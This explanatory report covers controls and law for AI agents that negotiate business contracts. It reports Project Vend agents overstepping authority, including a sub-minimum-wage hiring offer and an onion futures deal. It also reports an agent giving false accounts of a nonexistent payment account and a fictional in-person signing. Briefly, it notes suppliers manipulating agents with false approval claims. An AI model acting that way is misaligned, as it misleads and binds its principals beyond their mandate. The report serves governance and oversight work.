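# Human review of commercial terms when AI agents make business deals

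## Agents that make deals and the people who check them

In human review of commercial terms, lawyers and compliance officers check the promises a company makes in its deals. Until recently, one person negotiated a deal and others checked it. Large companies now let software do some of the negotiating. Newer negotiating software uses language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can discuss almost any clause in ordinary prose.

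An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending offers or placing orders, towards a goal someone has set. The person or company it acts for is its principal. If the agent accepts a bad offer, the principal is usually bound by it because of attribution, the legal rule that treats an automated system's action as the action of a particular person or company. The people who check deals struggle mostly with volume, because an agent can negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once while a lawyer reads one contract at a time.

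### What a supplier contract contains

Commercial terms are what the parties promise each other on matters such as price, quantity, duration, payment, liability, exclusivity and data use. In a two-page contract for cardboard boxes, for example, the supplier agrees to deliver 40,000 boxes over twelve months at $1.10 each, and the customer agrees to pay each invoice within 45 days. If late or faulty boxes stop the customer's packing line, the supplier owes damages up to $44,000, the contract's yearly value. The contract renews for another year unless one side gives 60 days' notice. The supplier may not show the customer's sales forecasts to anyone else.

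A 3% discount on this $44,000 order of boxes saves the buyer $1,320. If the buyer then forgets the notice date, the company is committed to another $44,000 of boxes, whether or not it wants them. If the buyer got the discount by agreeing to a lower cap on damages, one stopped shift may wipe out the whole saving. The terms that worry lawyers tend to cost nothing until something goes wrong. Price is the easiest term to compare, so it dominates the published results on automated negotiation.

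### How companies controlled deals before AI

Most companies of any size keep an authority matrix, a table of who may approve which commitments, by type and value. A simple one for purchasing, made up for illustration, could look like this:

| Commitment | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Standard purchase up to $50,000 a year | Buyer |
| Standard purchase from $50,000 to $500,000 a year | Head of purchasing |
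| Standard purchase above $500,000 a year | Chief financial officer |
| Exclusivity, or a term over three years, at any value | Head of purchasing and legal |
| Supplier handles personal data, at any value | Legal and compliance |

Under this table, a buyer could sign the box contract alone. If the contract included a promise to buy boxes from nobody else, it would have to go to the head of purchasing and a lawyer, even though its value would be the same. Passing a deal to a more senior person, or from an agent to a person, is called escalation. A careful company also applies the limits to the whole commitment rather than to each order, because otherwise a buyer could split a $90,000 purchase into two halves and approve both.

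The matrix works alongside separation of duties, under which the person who wants a deal cannot approve it. The deal owner is the business employee or unit that wants the deal and takes the credit for it. The reviewer is the lawyer or compliance officer who checks the deal and can refuse it. Separating these roles makes it harder for a buyer to favour a friend's firm, and it also protects the company when a deal owner is simply too enthusiastic.

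Using an agent can undo this separation without anyone noticing, because whoever writes the agent's instructions approves in advance every deal that fits them. If the deal owner can raise the agent's price ceiling without asking anyone, the deal owner is approving deals again, even if that is officially someone else's job.

Legal and compliance do different jobs, though small companies often give both to one person. The legal department checks what the contract will oblige the company to do, what the company can recover if the supplier fails, and whether a court would enforce the wording. Compliance checks whether the company may do this deal with this party, given sanctions, bribery law, competition law, data protection and its own policies. A box contract with flawless wording is still forbidden if the supplier's owner is on a sanctions list, while one that doesn't cap the customer's own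 liability may be lawful but still a very bad idea. To avoid arguing each clause afresh, legal departments often keep a playbook, which lists preferred, acceptable and forbidden wordings for each clause. Playbooks began as guidance for junior lawyers and buyers, but they are also convenient to give to software.

AI agents have changed what general counsel are responsible for. PYMNTS's *Legal Departments Move From Testing AI to Governing It* (2026) reports the view of Reece Clark, a technology lawyer at the firm Polsinelli, that general counsel judged AI tools on risk and return in 2025 and in 2026 manage systems that can make decisions without continuous human intervention. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits the way automated dealing has developed.

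### From reorder rules to negotiating software

The oldest form of automated dealing is the reorder rule. Suppose a factory uses 800 boxes a week, delivery takes two weeks, and the planner wants 400 boxes in reserve. The stock system orders more whenever the count falls to 800 × 2 + 400 = 2,000. People have already agreed on the price, payment date and liability in a contract that covers all the orders. The software picks only the day of each order, so individual orders contain no new terms for a lawyer to review.

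Electronic auctions also automated pricing. Suppliers bid against each other online, often within a couple of hours. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, the Danish shipping company Maersk had run more than 10,000 of these auctions by June 2023, and the American retailer Walmart used them for 65% of its indirect spending (roughly, what it buys for its own use rather than for resale) in 2022. Buyers at both companies exercise most of their judgement before bidding starts, when they vet the bidders and score them on matters such as quality and service. The winner gets the business, and nobody reopens the result.

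Pactum, a California-based company with engineers in Estonia, automated the bargaining itself. It targeted the "long tail" of small suppliers whose contracts purchasing managers have no time to renegotiate. Kahn (2021) reported in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* that Pactum's negotiation experts first ask the customer what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade against each other, and which red lines it will not cross. The software then questions the supplier by chat to learn its priorities, and looks for the deal that is worth most to the customer while leaving the supplier reasonably content.

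The red lines and permitted trades form a mandate, the written limits within which an agent may agree to terms without asking a person. At Walmart, Pactum's first customer, the mandate covered more than price. MIT Sloan Management Review lists trades that business units can allow such a chatbot to make: a discount in return for earlier payment, a 60-day notice period in place of a right to terminate at will, or a chance for the supplier to sell more products. Once the chatbot is running, the human buyer no longer takes part in the negotiation. Walmart began with small suppliers in one country and later added mid-sized suppliers and more countries.

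The published results are good but vary widely. In 2021 Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Kahn that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal. Two years later Walmart reported agreements with about 68% of the suppliers it approached and an average saving of 3%, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech account of a Bloomberg story. MIT Sloan Management Review put the average saving at 7% to 10%. About 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, but a business-school case, *Pactum's AI contract negotiations*, describes trouble maintaining supplier relationships at the two pilot companies, Walmart and Maersk.

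These figures cover different years and groups of suppliers, and they appear to come from Walmart or Pactum, both of which had reasons to publish flattering ones. Pactum's fees in 2021, for example, included either a quarter of the first year's gains or a charge for each successful negotiation. The larger problem for a reviewer is that the figures all measure savings, agreement or supplier satisfaction, and none shows how many deals contained a term Walmart later regretted.

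Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that by July 2025 Walmart's software was agreeing replenishment terms without human approval for low-margin items that the company buys often, while at Maersk a human expert approved the final agreement. Walmart's programme was still running in 2026, when Procurement Magazine (2026) described the company's use of Pactum for payment terms and price discounts as deployment at scale. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) also names Maersk and Vodafone as companies running AI negotiators at scale under binding contracts, and judges that the rules for governing those agents still lag behind their use.

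### What language models change

In 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review assured readers that automated procurement tools were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always led to the same result and surprises were impossible. That assurance does not apply to agents built on language models, which can answer the same message differently on two occasions and propose wording that nobody at the company has seen before. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites Pactum's own product page and describes the software Walmart now uses as a set of language-model agents. If that description is right, the older savings figures come from a different kind of product.

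Liang and Xu also list the controls that companies use with such agents in practice: approval rules, databases for checking costs, escalation procedures, and points where a person must sign off. They left these out of their experiments to see how the bare models bargain. Without these controls, the agent's whole mandate has to come from the prompt (the written instructions a model receives). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran looser trials with real goods in Project Vend and Project Deal, where the agents' mistakes went well beyond paying a bad price.

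Other agents work on the wording of contracts. Revilla and Saenz mention that the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices uses a tool from the legal-software firm Luminance that marks up contracts, such as non-disclosure agreements, on its own. The tool is close to a playbook turned into software. Non-disclosure agreements are a sensible place to start because they are short and much alike.

### How many companies do this

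Good figures are easy to find for AI agents in general, but not for agents that make deals. *The state of AI in 2026*, a yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Those numbers include agents that write software, which 31% of the larger companies were already scaling, so they are weak evidence of how widely agents are used for contracts.

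Far fewer companies let agents decide alone. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT-services firm, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and found that 10% of the organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, a Russian report of the study. Zycus, a seller of procurement software, published a survey of 240 senior procurement leaders in which 82% were open to agents negotiating purchases for them and 6% already had agents doing so. The 6% figure is more believable, because a vendor's survey is more likely to overstate interest than understate it.

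The research firm Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives in March and April 2026, all at organisations with at least $500 million in revenue. IT-Online's *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (2026) reports that only 18% had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve, the lowest score among the seven preparations Gartner asked about. Yet 63% of respondents in a survey from Ivalua (2026), a procurement-software vendor, called human approval of critical decisions non-negotiable. Many companies seem to agree that a person must approve the important deals but have not written down which deals those are.

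### Before, during and after the deal

A person can control an agent's deals at three points, and most companies will need some of each.

People set the mandate before the deal. This takes little work, because one decision covers thousands of agreements, but a mandate covers only what its writers foresaw. Gartner advises starting with two or three processes and writing down what experienced buyers know about acceptable trade-offs, exceptions and when to escalate. Software can then enforce some of it. Pactum (2026) sells an agent that compares each purchase request with approved price lists and preferred suppliers before any negotiation starts. The agent can correct a discrepancy itself or flag it to a buyer, and a company should decide which it wants.

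During the deal, a person acts at an approval gate, a point at which the deal cannot proceed until that person decides. Maersk's final approval is one example. The gate is the only control in which a person reviews the actual terms before they bind the company, but it slows every deal. It also depends on the reviewer's attention and judgment. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated approval requests, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Either one can lead the reviewer to approve every deal, including those with bad terms.

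After an agent makes a deal, people can audit it and sometimes reverse it. Audits show what the agent has been accepting, and they can help a company estimate its reviewers' detection rate, the share of harmful terms or actions that they catch. Reversing a deal is harder. A company that finds a mistake in the box contract in month two may be stuck with it until month twelve, unless the contract has an exit clause or the supplier agrees to release the company.

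Walmart has built all three controls into a product for ordinary shoppers. The tools it announced in October 2026 let customers set a spending limit for an AI agent or require approval of each transaction, track the agent's purchases separately, and withdraw its access at any time, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Withdrawing access does not undo purchases the agent has already made.

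### An invented manufacturer

The company in this example and its numbers are invented to make later calculations concrete. It is a manufacturer whose purchasing agent makes 4,000 supplier agreements a year, including the box contract. Two reviewers check the agreements and together have 1,400 hours a year for the work. Each review takes 45 minutes and costs $90.

Reviewing every agreement would take 4,000 × 0.75 = 3,000 hours and cost $360,000. The reviewers have less than half of those hours. If they did nothing else, they could review 1,866 agreements a year, about 47% of the total, for roughly $168,000. The other 2,134 would take effect without either reviewer reading them.

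## When an agent's agreement binds the company

The invented manufacturer's reviewers have no time to read most of its agreements, so they might not read next year's box contract. Suppose the supplier offers to cut its price from $1.10 to $1.05 a box if the manufacturer buys all its boxes from that supplier for three years. The purchasing agent is instructed to reduce costs, so it accepts, which saves the manufacturer $2,000 a year. The authority matrix shown earlier requires special approval for exclusive deals, but nobody at the manufacturer authorised this one.

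Three weeks later a reviewer opens the contract during a spot check. The warehouse has already taken one delivery, and a rival has offered the same boxes at $0.95. Keeping the promise would cost the manufacturer about $0.10 × 40,000 × 3 = $12,000.

Now that the agent has accepted, the reviewer can no longer refuse the deal. Unless the contract has an exit clause or the supplier consents, she needs a legal ground for setting the term aside. These grounds are narrow, and most depend on what the supplier knew rather than on how badly the agent behaved.

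### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts rules for international trade, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Countries can copy a model law into their own legislation, and it has no force until they do. UNCITRAL (2025) published this one with a guide for legislators and judges. It covers any computer system that can act without a person reviewing each action. It expressly includes systems that are not deterministic, so it covers agents built on language models.

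Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 determines whose action the acceptance was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, for example in a contract between them or by accepting an online marketplace's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution.

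Many companies rent agents that a vendor runs, so the user isn't always obvious. UNCITRAL advises courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action. They can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefits from the deal and what is customary between the parties. That person doesn't have to know what the system did. The manufacturer put the agent to work buying boxes, gave it its instructions and gets the discount, so the acceptance is the manufacturer's even if the vendor's servers sent the message.

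Attribution leaves open whether the manufacturer can undo the contract, which depends on ordinary contract law, such as the rules on mistake. The Model Law does not change that law or any separate duty of human oversight, such as those in the EU's AI Act. Article 10 would normally stop a company from using its software as an excuse for breaking the law, for example if the manufacturer's exclusive deal infringed competition rules.

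Article 8 adds a defence that countries may enact or leave out. Under it, the supplier cannot rely on the agent's acceptance if both of these conditions hold:

- The manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

For the first condition, a judge would ask what a reasonable company would have expected, given the type of deal, the customs of the trade and what the company could have learned about the system. A company that deploys a language model knowing that the model can agree to almost any clause will struggle to argue that an unusual clause was unforeseeable. That argument will probably get harder to make as more agents' mistakes become public.

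The second condition protects a supplier that bargained innocently. Suppliers often offer a discount in return for exclusivity, and most would see nothing odd in a quick acceptance. The manufacturer would have a much stronger case if its buyer had told the supplier last year that the company never signs exclusive deals.

A successful defence need not undo the whole contract. As UNCITRAL explains, a party can use Article 8 to deny that a contract includes a particular term, so the manufacturer might keep the boxes and drop the exclusivity term. The supplier would then want its five cents back, and the Model Law has no rule on that. The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8, and a supplier's standard terms may well do so.

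### Which countries have enacted it

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law so far, but the official record is incomplete. The overview UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September 2026 has no column for this 2024 law, so an enactment could have gone unlisted.

Some countries have legislated on the subject in other ways. The Mauritian Parliament's *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, of May 2026, provides for the recognition of contracts formed through "automated message systems". That phrase comes from a 2005 UN convention, so Mauritius may have drawn on the older text. The United Arab Emirates also has legislation on the use of AI in commerce. More may follow, because the Commonwealth's own model law aims to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

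Older rules on the form of a contract can also put an agent's agreement in doubt. Russia, Argentina and Vietnam are among the countries that still require contracts for international sales of goods to be in writing, and lawyers can argue over whether an agent's messages meet that requirement. A company that wants to keep a deal its agent made with a supplier in one of these countries should get a signed document.

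### American rules on electronic agents

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, addresses how automated contracts are formed. Forty-nine states have adopted it, and New York has its own law. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without review by an individual. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms.

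The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

The exclusive box deal can be a contract under either statute. Neither fully settles who bears the cost of an agent's bad decision, because UETA's section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, and E-SIGN does the same with attribution. The UETA drafters' commentary treats a program as a tool and generally holds whoever uses it responsible for the results.

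Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the program offered no chance to catch the error and the individual reports it promptly and has not benefited from the goods. This helps a person who types 100 instead of 10 on a supplier's website, but not the manufacturer, whose own program made the choice.

### Actual and apparent authority

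Under agency law, an agent can bind a company through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the company has authorized it to do. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do because of something the company has said or done. A purchasing manager with a company business card can usually bind the employer to an ordinary purchase, even if a private memo forbids it, unless the supplier has read the memo.

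If the manufacturer's mandate ruled out exclusivity, the agent had no actual authority to agree to it. If the mandate said only "reduce packaging costs", whether the agent had actual authority is open to argument. Apparent authority is the harder problem for the manufacturer. The manufacturer presented the agent to suppliers as its packaging buyer, and a supplier could reasonably believe that a buyer may trade exclusivity for a discount, even if the agent's settings contained a limit the supplier couldn't see.

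A principal that learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps taking its benefits may also ratify it, or approve it after the event. The manufacturer took the first delivery before anyone in authority knew about the exclusivity. If the warehouse accepts a second delivery after the reviewer has read the contract, the supplier will say that the company has approved the deal. The reviewer should therefore write to the supplier the same day, reject the exclusivity and state that any further boxes are ordinary purchases.

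These rules are harder to apply to software because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, since only a person can legally be an agent. A court could still borrow the idea of apparent authority, and the Model Law does not displace agency law. But a court that treated the program literally as a tool would consider the acceptance the manufacturer's own and never reach the question of authority. That would leave the manufacturer worse off than if a junior buyer had sent the acceptance.

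### What courts have decided

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided whether trades made by software at absurd prices could stand. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine stopped the program that normally supplied the market with prices. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, by buying the currency ether at whatever price was on offer. Almost all the remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

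The court held, by four judges to one, that Quoine had broken its contract, because its own terms made completed trades final. Quoine had argued that the trades were void for mistake, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short, and he did not know that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them.

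Both programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, and a known person had chosen the disputed price. When a language model agrees to a clause during a chat, nobody has chosen that clause in advance, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine. The Model Law's drafters considered a rule that would have directed judges to the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but they dropped it and left the question to the courts.

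*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is more famous but less useful for business contracts. After a death in his family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket, though another page on the site said he could not. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

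The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline carelessly gave a customer false information and he relied on it. It did not decide that a chatbot could agree to new contract terms. For the manufacturer, the case mainly shows that the argument "the agent did it, not us" is unlikely to succeed.

California has since put a similar idea into a statute, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant keeps its other defences, and because the statute concerns claims for harm, it doesn't determine whether a contract exists. No senior court seems to have ruled yet on a language-model agent that exceeded its mandate in a business deal.

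### Strict attribution or a defence for errors

Lawyers disagree about how much of the risk the user of an agent should bear. Supporters of strict attribution can point out that the manufacturer chose the agent, set its limits and could have tested it, while the supplier saw only an acceptance. A generous defence would also let the manufacturer cancel surprisingly bad deals and keep surprisingly good ones. If its agent made one deal $12,000 better than expected and another $12,000 worse, the manufacturer would come out $12,000 ahead at its suppliers' expense. It would also have little reason to buy a more reliable agent.

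One argument for a defence compares the agent to a junior buyer. If the supplier knows that the buyer has no authority to agree to exclusivity, the company does not have to honour the promise. It would be strange for the company to lose that protection because it used software instead. The supplier may also have caused the error, for example by sending text designed to confuse the agent. The majority's test in *Quoine* also leaves a gap when both sides use software, because no person on the supplier's side knows about the mistake when the deal is made. The company can then be bound by a mistake that any salesperson would have noticed.

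Article 8 addresses most of both arguments by making the defence depend on what the other side knew. The manufacturer can't cancel a deal merely because it turned out badly, and the supplier can't profit from an error it noticed or should have noticed. The article is optional because some objected during the drafting that a separate rule was unnecessary and might interfere with countries' existing law. It also doesn't specify what a supplier "should have known" when its own agent ran the chat and no employee read it. Until courts settle that, a reviewer should assume that the deal binds the company.

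### The European Law Institute's draft terms

Companies can settle many of these questions between themselves without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, is preparing standard clauses for this purpose with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May 2026 that the institute has not approved. In July UNCITRAL told its secretariat to cooperate on the project, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by observers from a Russian research centre.

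Two companies could put the terms in a framework agreement, a contract that governs all their later deals, or an online marketplace could impose them on its users. As in Article 7, the starting point is that each company bears the legal effects of what its system does. The draft then offers four ways to handle an "unexpected outcome", which lead to very different results for the box contract.

| Option | Treatment of an unexpected outcome | The exclusive deal, found after three weeks |
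|---|---|---|
| A | It does not bind the user | The manufacturer escapes |
| B | The user must object promptly, and both parties may then agree to release it | The manufacturer needs the supplier's consent |
| C | It does not bind the user, who must promptly reject or accept it | The manufacturer probably escapes, though the draft gives no consequence for late notice |
| D | It does not bind the user who rejects it promptly; otherwise it does | The deal binds the manufacturer unless three weeks counts as prompt |

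In practice, Option B is little more than a right to ask, though it sounds like a right to object. Option D is the clearest for both sides if they replace "promptly" with a number of days.

Options A, C and D also depend on how the contract defines an unexpected outcome, and the draft offers three definitions. The first is anything outside the limits written in the contract. If those limits cover only price, quantity and delivery, the exclusive deal plainly qualifies. The second is anything that was not reasonable to expect, which brings back most of the uncertainty of Article 8. The third is anything outside the limits the user set in its own system, so the manufacturer loses if nobody told the agent to refuse exclusivity. The first definition is best for a company that wants its reviewers to have something definite to enforce.

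The protection comes with duties. Each company warrants that its system's settings match the limits in the contract, so a manufacturer that forgot to enter a limit may itself be in breach. The parties can also list which systems are eligible. Under one version of the draft, a company that uses any other system must compensate its partner for the resulting losses, and may lose the right to object to unexpected outcomes. A company could face these consequences if its vendor replaces the listed system with a new one.

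### Clauses that preserve review

A company can go further than the draft and write its review process into the contract. This works because Article 5 of the Model Law overrides only the objection that no human took part. UNCITRAL notes that a contractual requirement of human involvement can still prevent an automated action from taking effect. Three clauses are worth including, and the manufacturer could have used any of them to stop the exclusive deal.

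The simplest is a stated limit on the agent's authority:

> Our purchasing software may agree price, quantity and delivery dates. It has no authority to agree exclusivity, a term longer than twelve months, or any change to this clause.

The supplier must receive this clause before the bargaining starts. It can then no longer claim it reasonably believed the agent could grant exclusivity, and the second condition of Article 8 becomes much easier to prove. The last few words of the clause matter as much as the rest, because an agent that can negotiate any wording can also negotiate away its own limits. Only named people should be able to change the clause. The mandate determines what belongs on the permitted list.

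A confirmation step suits terms that the company might accept after a proper look:

> Any other term takes effect only when a member of our legal department confirms it in writing.

The clause puts the approval requirement into the contract. If the requirement is only a setting in the manufacturer's software, an agent that skips it and sends an acceptance may still create a deal. With the clause, the supplier has only a proposal until a lawyer replies. The manufacturer doesn't have time to review every term this way, so the clause should cover only those important enough to justify a delay.

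Under one term in the ELI draft, each party promises not to challenge a deal solely because a system acted without human supervision. The term allows challenges based on other parts of the contract, so a confirmation clause should remain effective, but it would be wise for the contract to say this expressly.

The third clause gives the company time to correct errors after the agent has agreed:

> If either party's software agrees to a term, that party may cancel the term by giving notice within ten working days. The buyer will pay the contract price for goods already delivered.

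This lets the agent close deals at full speed, but the ten-day window is only useful if someone reads the agreement before it ends. The manufacturer's reviewers can't read most agreements, so the ten days would often run out before anyone had opened the file. Software therefore has to flag contracts with exclusivity or other unusual terms so that the reviewers read those first. In the box case, the reviewer would have needed to find the clause a week earlier than she did.

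Suppliers will sometimes refuse such a window or ask for a higher price, because they can't safely buy cardboard or turn away other customers until it closes. For most purchases, the stated limit is better, since it costs the supplier nothing and doesn't require anyone to read anything in time. The confirmation step is better for large or unusual deals, where a few days' delay matters less.

These clauses won't help if the rest of the company ignores them. If the warehouse keeps accepting boxes under an unconfirmed contract, the supplier can argue that the manufacturer has waived the confirmation requirement by its conduct. The purchasing system should hold the order until the confirmation arrives.

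### Recovering the loss from the vendor

A manufacturer that has to honour the exclusive deal may want its software vendor to pay the $12,000. The Model Law does not affect such a claim, which depends almost entirely on the manufacturer's contract with the vendor. In 2025 the ELI adopted model rules that cover the supply of digital assistants used for consumer contracts, but its draft for business deals covers only the companies that trade with each other.

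The claim against the vendor is strongest if the manufacturer told the agent to refuse exclusivity and the agent accepted it anyway. If nobody set that limit, the vendor will say the product worked as configured. The manufacturer therefore needs a dated record of the agent's settings as well as the negotiation log.

Even a company with a good claim may recover little. Business software contracts often cap the vendor's total liability at about one year's fees and exclude lost profits. A $12,000 loss might fit under the cap, but an agent that makes an error once is likely to repeat it. Suppose the manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for the agent, and the agent grants the same kind of exclusivity in 50 contracts before anyone notices. At $12,000 each, the loss is $600,000, but the vendor would owe at most $60,000. A customer that wants a higher cap, at least for cases where the agent breaks a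 limit the customer has set, should ask for it before buying the software.

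## What agents get wrong when they make deals

Because an agent's mistakes usually bind the company, reviewers need to know which errors to look for. If the manufacturer had told its purchasing agent never to agree to exclusivity, the exclusive box contract would breach those instructions, and a reviewer could find the breach by comparing the contract with the mandate. Paying $1.10 a box when a rival supplier charges $0.95 breaks no instruction, but it is a bad bargain that only someone who knows the market price will notice. If the agent agreed with a competing manufacturer that neither would pay more than $1.00 a box, the deal would probably break competition law however much money it saved, and few mandates contain enough law to rule it out.

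Most of the evidence on these errors comes from experiments in which the stakes were small or imaginary.

### A shop in an office

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

The first phase, in 2025, used the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic found that the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, sold them at a loss, and gave discount codes to customers who argued for them. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it was issuing them again within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed to have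 signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. Anyone who relied on the agent's own summary of its dealings would have believed both claims.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Anthropic let the agent see what it had paid for each item and told it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Weeks with a loss became rare. Prices rose and delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this required research among its most effective changes, and companies can add a similar checklist at very little cost.

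Several of the remaining errors concerned law and authority. An engineer asked the agent to agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. The agent and its supervising AI agent were ready to go ahead with 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the January price and $0.65. If onions cost $0.80 in January, the shop would owe 400 × $0.15 = $60. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. Another employee then mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans contracts of this kind, and the supervising agent cancelled the plan.

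The draft had a sensible price, correct arithmetic and clear terms. To stop it, a reviewer would have needed to know an obscure statute or, more realistically, to ask why a snack shop was speculating on onion prices. An unusual type of contract is a reason to call a lawyer even when its terms are clear.

The error in the wage offer was easier to spot. After an employee reported thefts from the shop's fridge, the agent tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The agent also had no authority to hire anyone.

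A vote on a name for the supervising agent also went wrong. An employee named Mihir had suggested "Big Dawg", and the agent accepted a colleague's unsupported claim that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. When then asked to change the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that Mihir himself was the elected chief executive, and the people running the trial had to step in. Similarly, a salesperson in a supplier negotiation could write, "Your head of purchasing has already approved this," and an agent that accepted the claim might record an approval that nobody gave.

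Anthropic gave the agent no payment interface, so a person checked each purchase. That kept the agent from spending money on its own, but the onion contract, the wage offer and the election all took place in chat, before anyone had to pay. A company that reviews deals only when the invoice arrives has the same gap, because by then the agent may already have bound the company to the deal.

Many of the employees were trying to trick the agent, so we can't tell from the trial how often ordinary customers would cause these errors. But suppliers have more to gain from tricking an agent than employees who wanted cheap metal cubes, so some may well try.

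### An approver with the same blind spots

Anthropic named the supervising agent Seymour Cash and made it the shop's chief executive. It set sales targets, and the shopkeeping agent had to ask it to approve financial decisions. The supervision was a success by two measures. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items.

The approval records show that the supervisor refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Some of the generosity seems to have moved from discounts to refunds and credits. Similarly, if a company watches only price when purchasing, its agent may concede a longer contract term or a larger minimum order instead, so reviewers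 should add up everything the company gave away.

Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks explains why they shared so many weaknesses. For example, neither raised the law that applied to the onion contract. A second check is most useful when the checker makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent proposes a harmful term in 5 of every 100 deals. A checker that misses one in five harmful terms, whatever their cause, would let one through. A copy of the agent that sees the same information might let four through, because it has to reject terms that the same model has just treated as acceptable.

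Copies of the same model can still make different decisions if they have different instructions, which is probably why this supervisor refused anything. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and prompts during the second phase, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so it is unclear how much of the 80% fall in discounts was due to the supervisor. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money despite the supervisor. The trial did not compare the supervisor with a human approver or with one built on a different model.

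### Bad deals that seem fair

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market where AI agents made deals without human approval. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend and explained in an interview of less than ten minutes what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how the agent should bargain. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend deploying agents this way.

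To compare models, Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the only one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee was randomly assigned Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These gaps were 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

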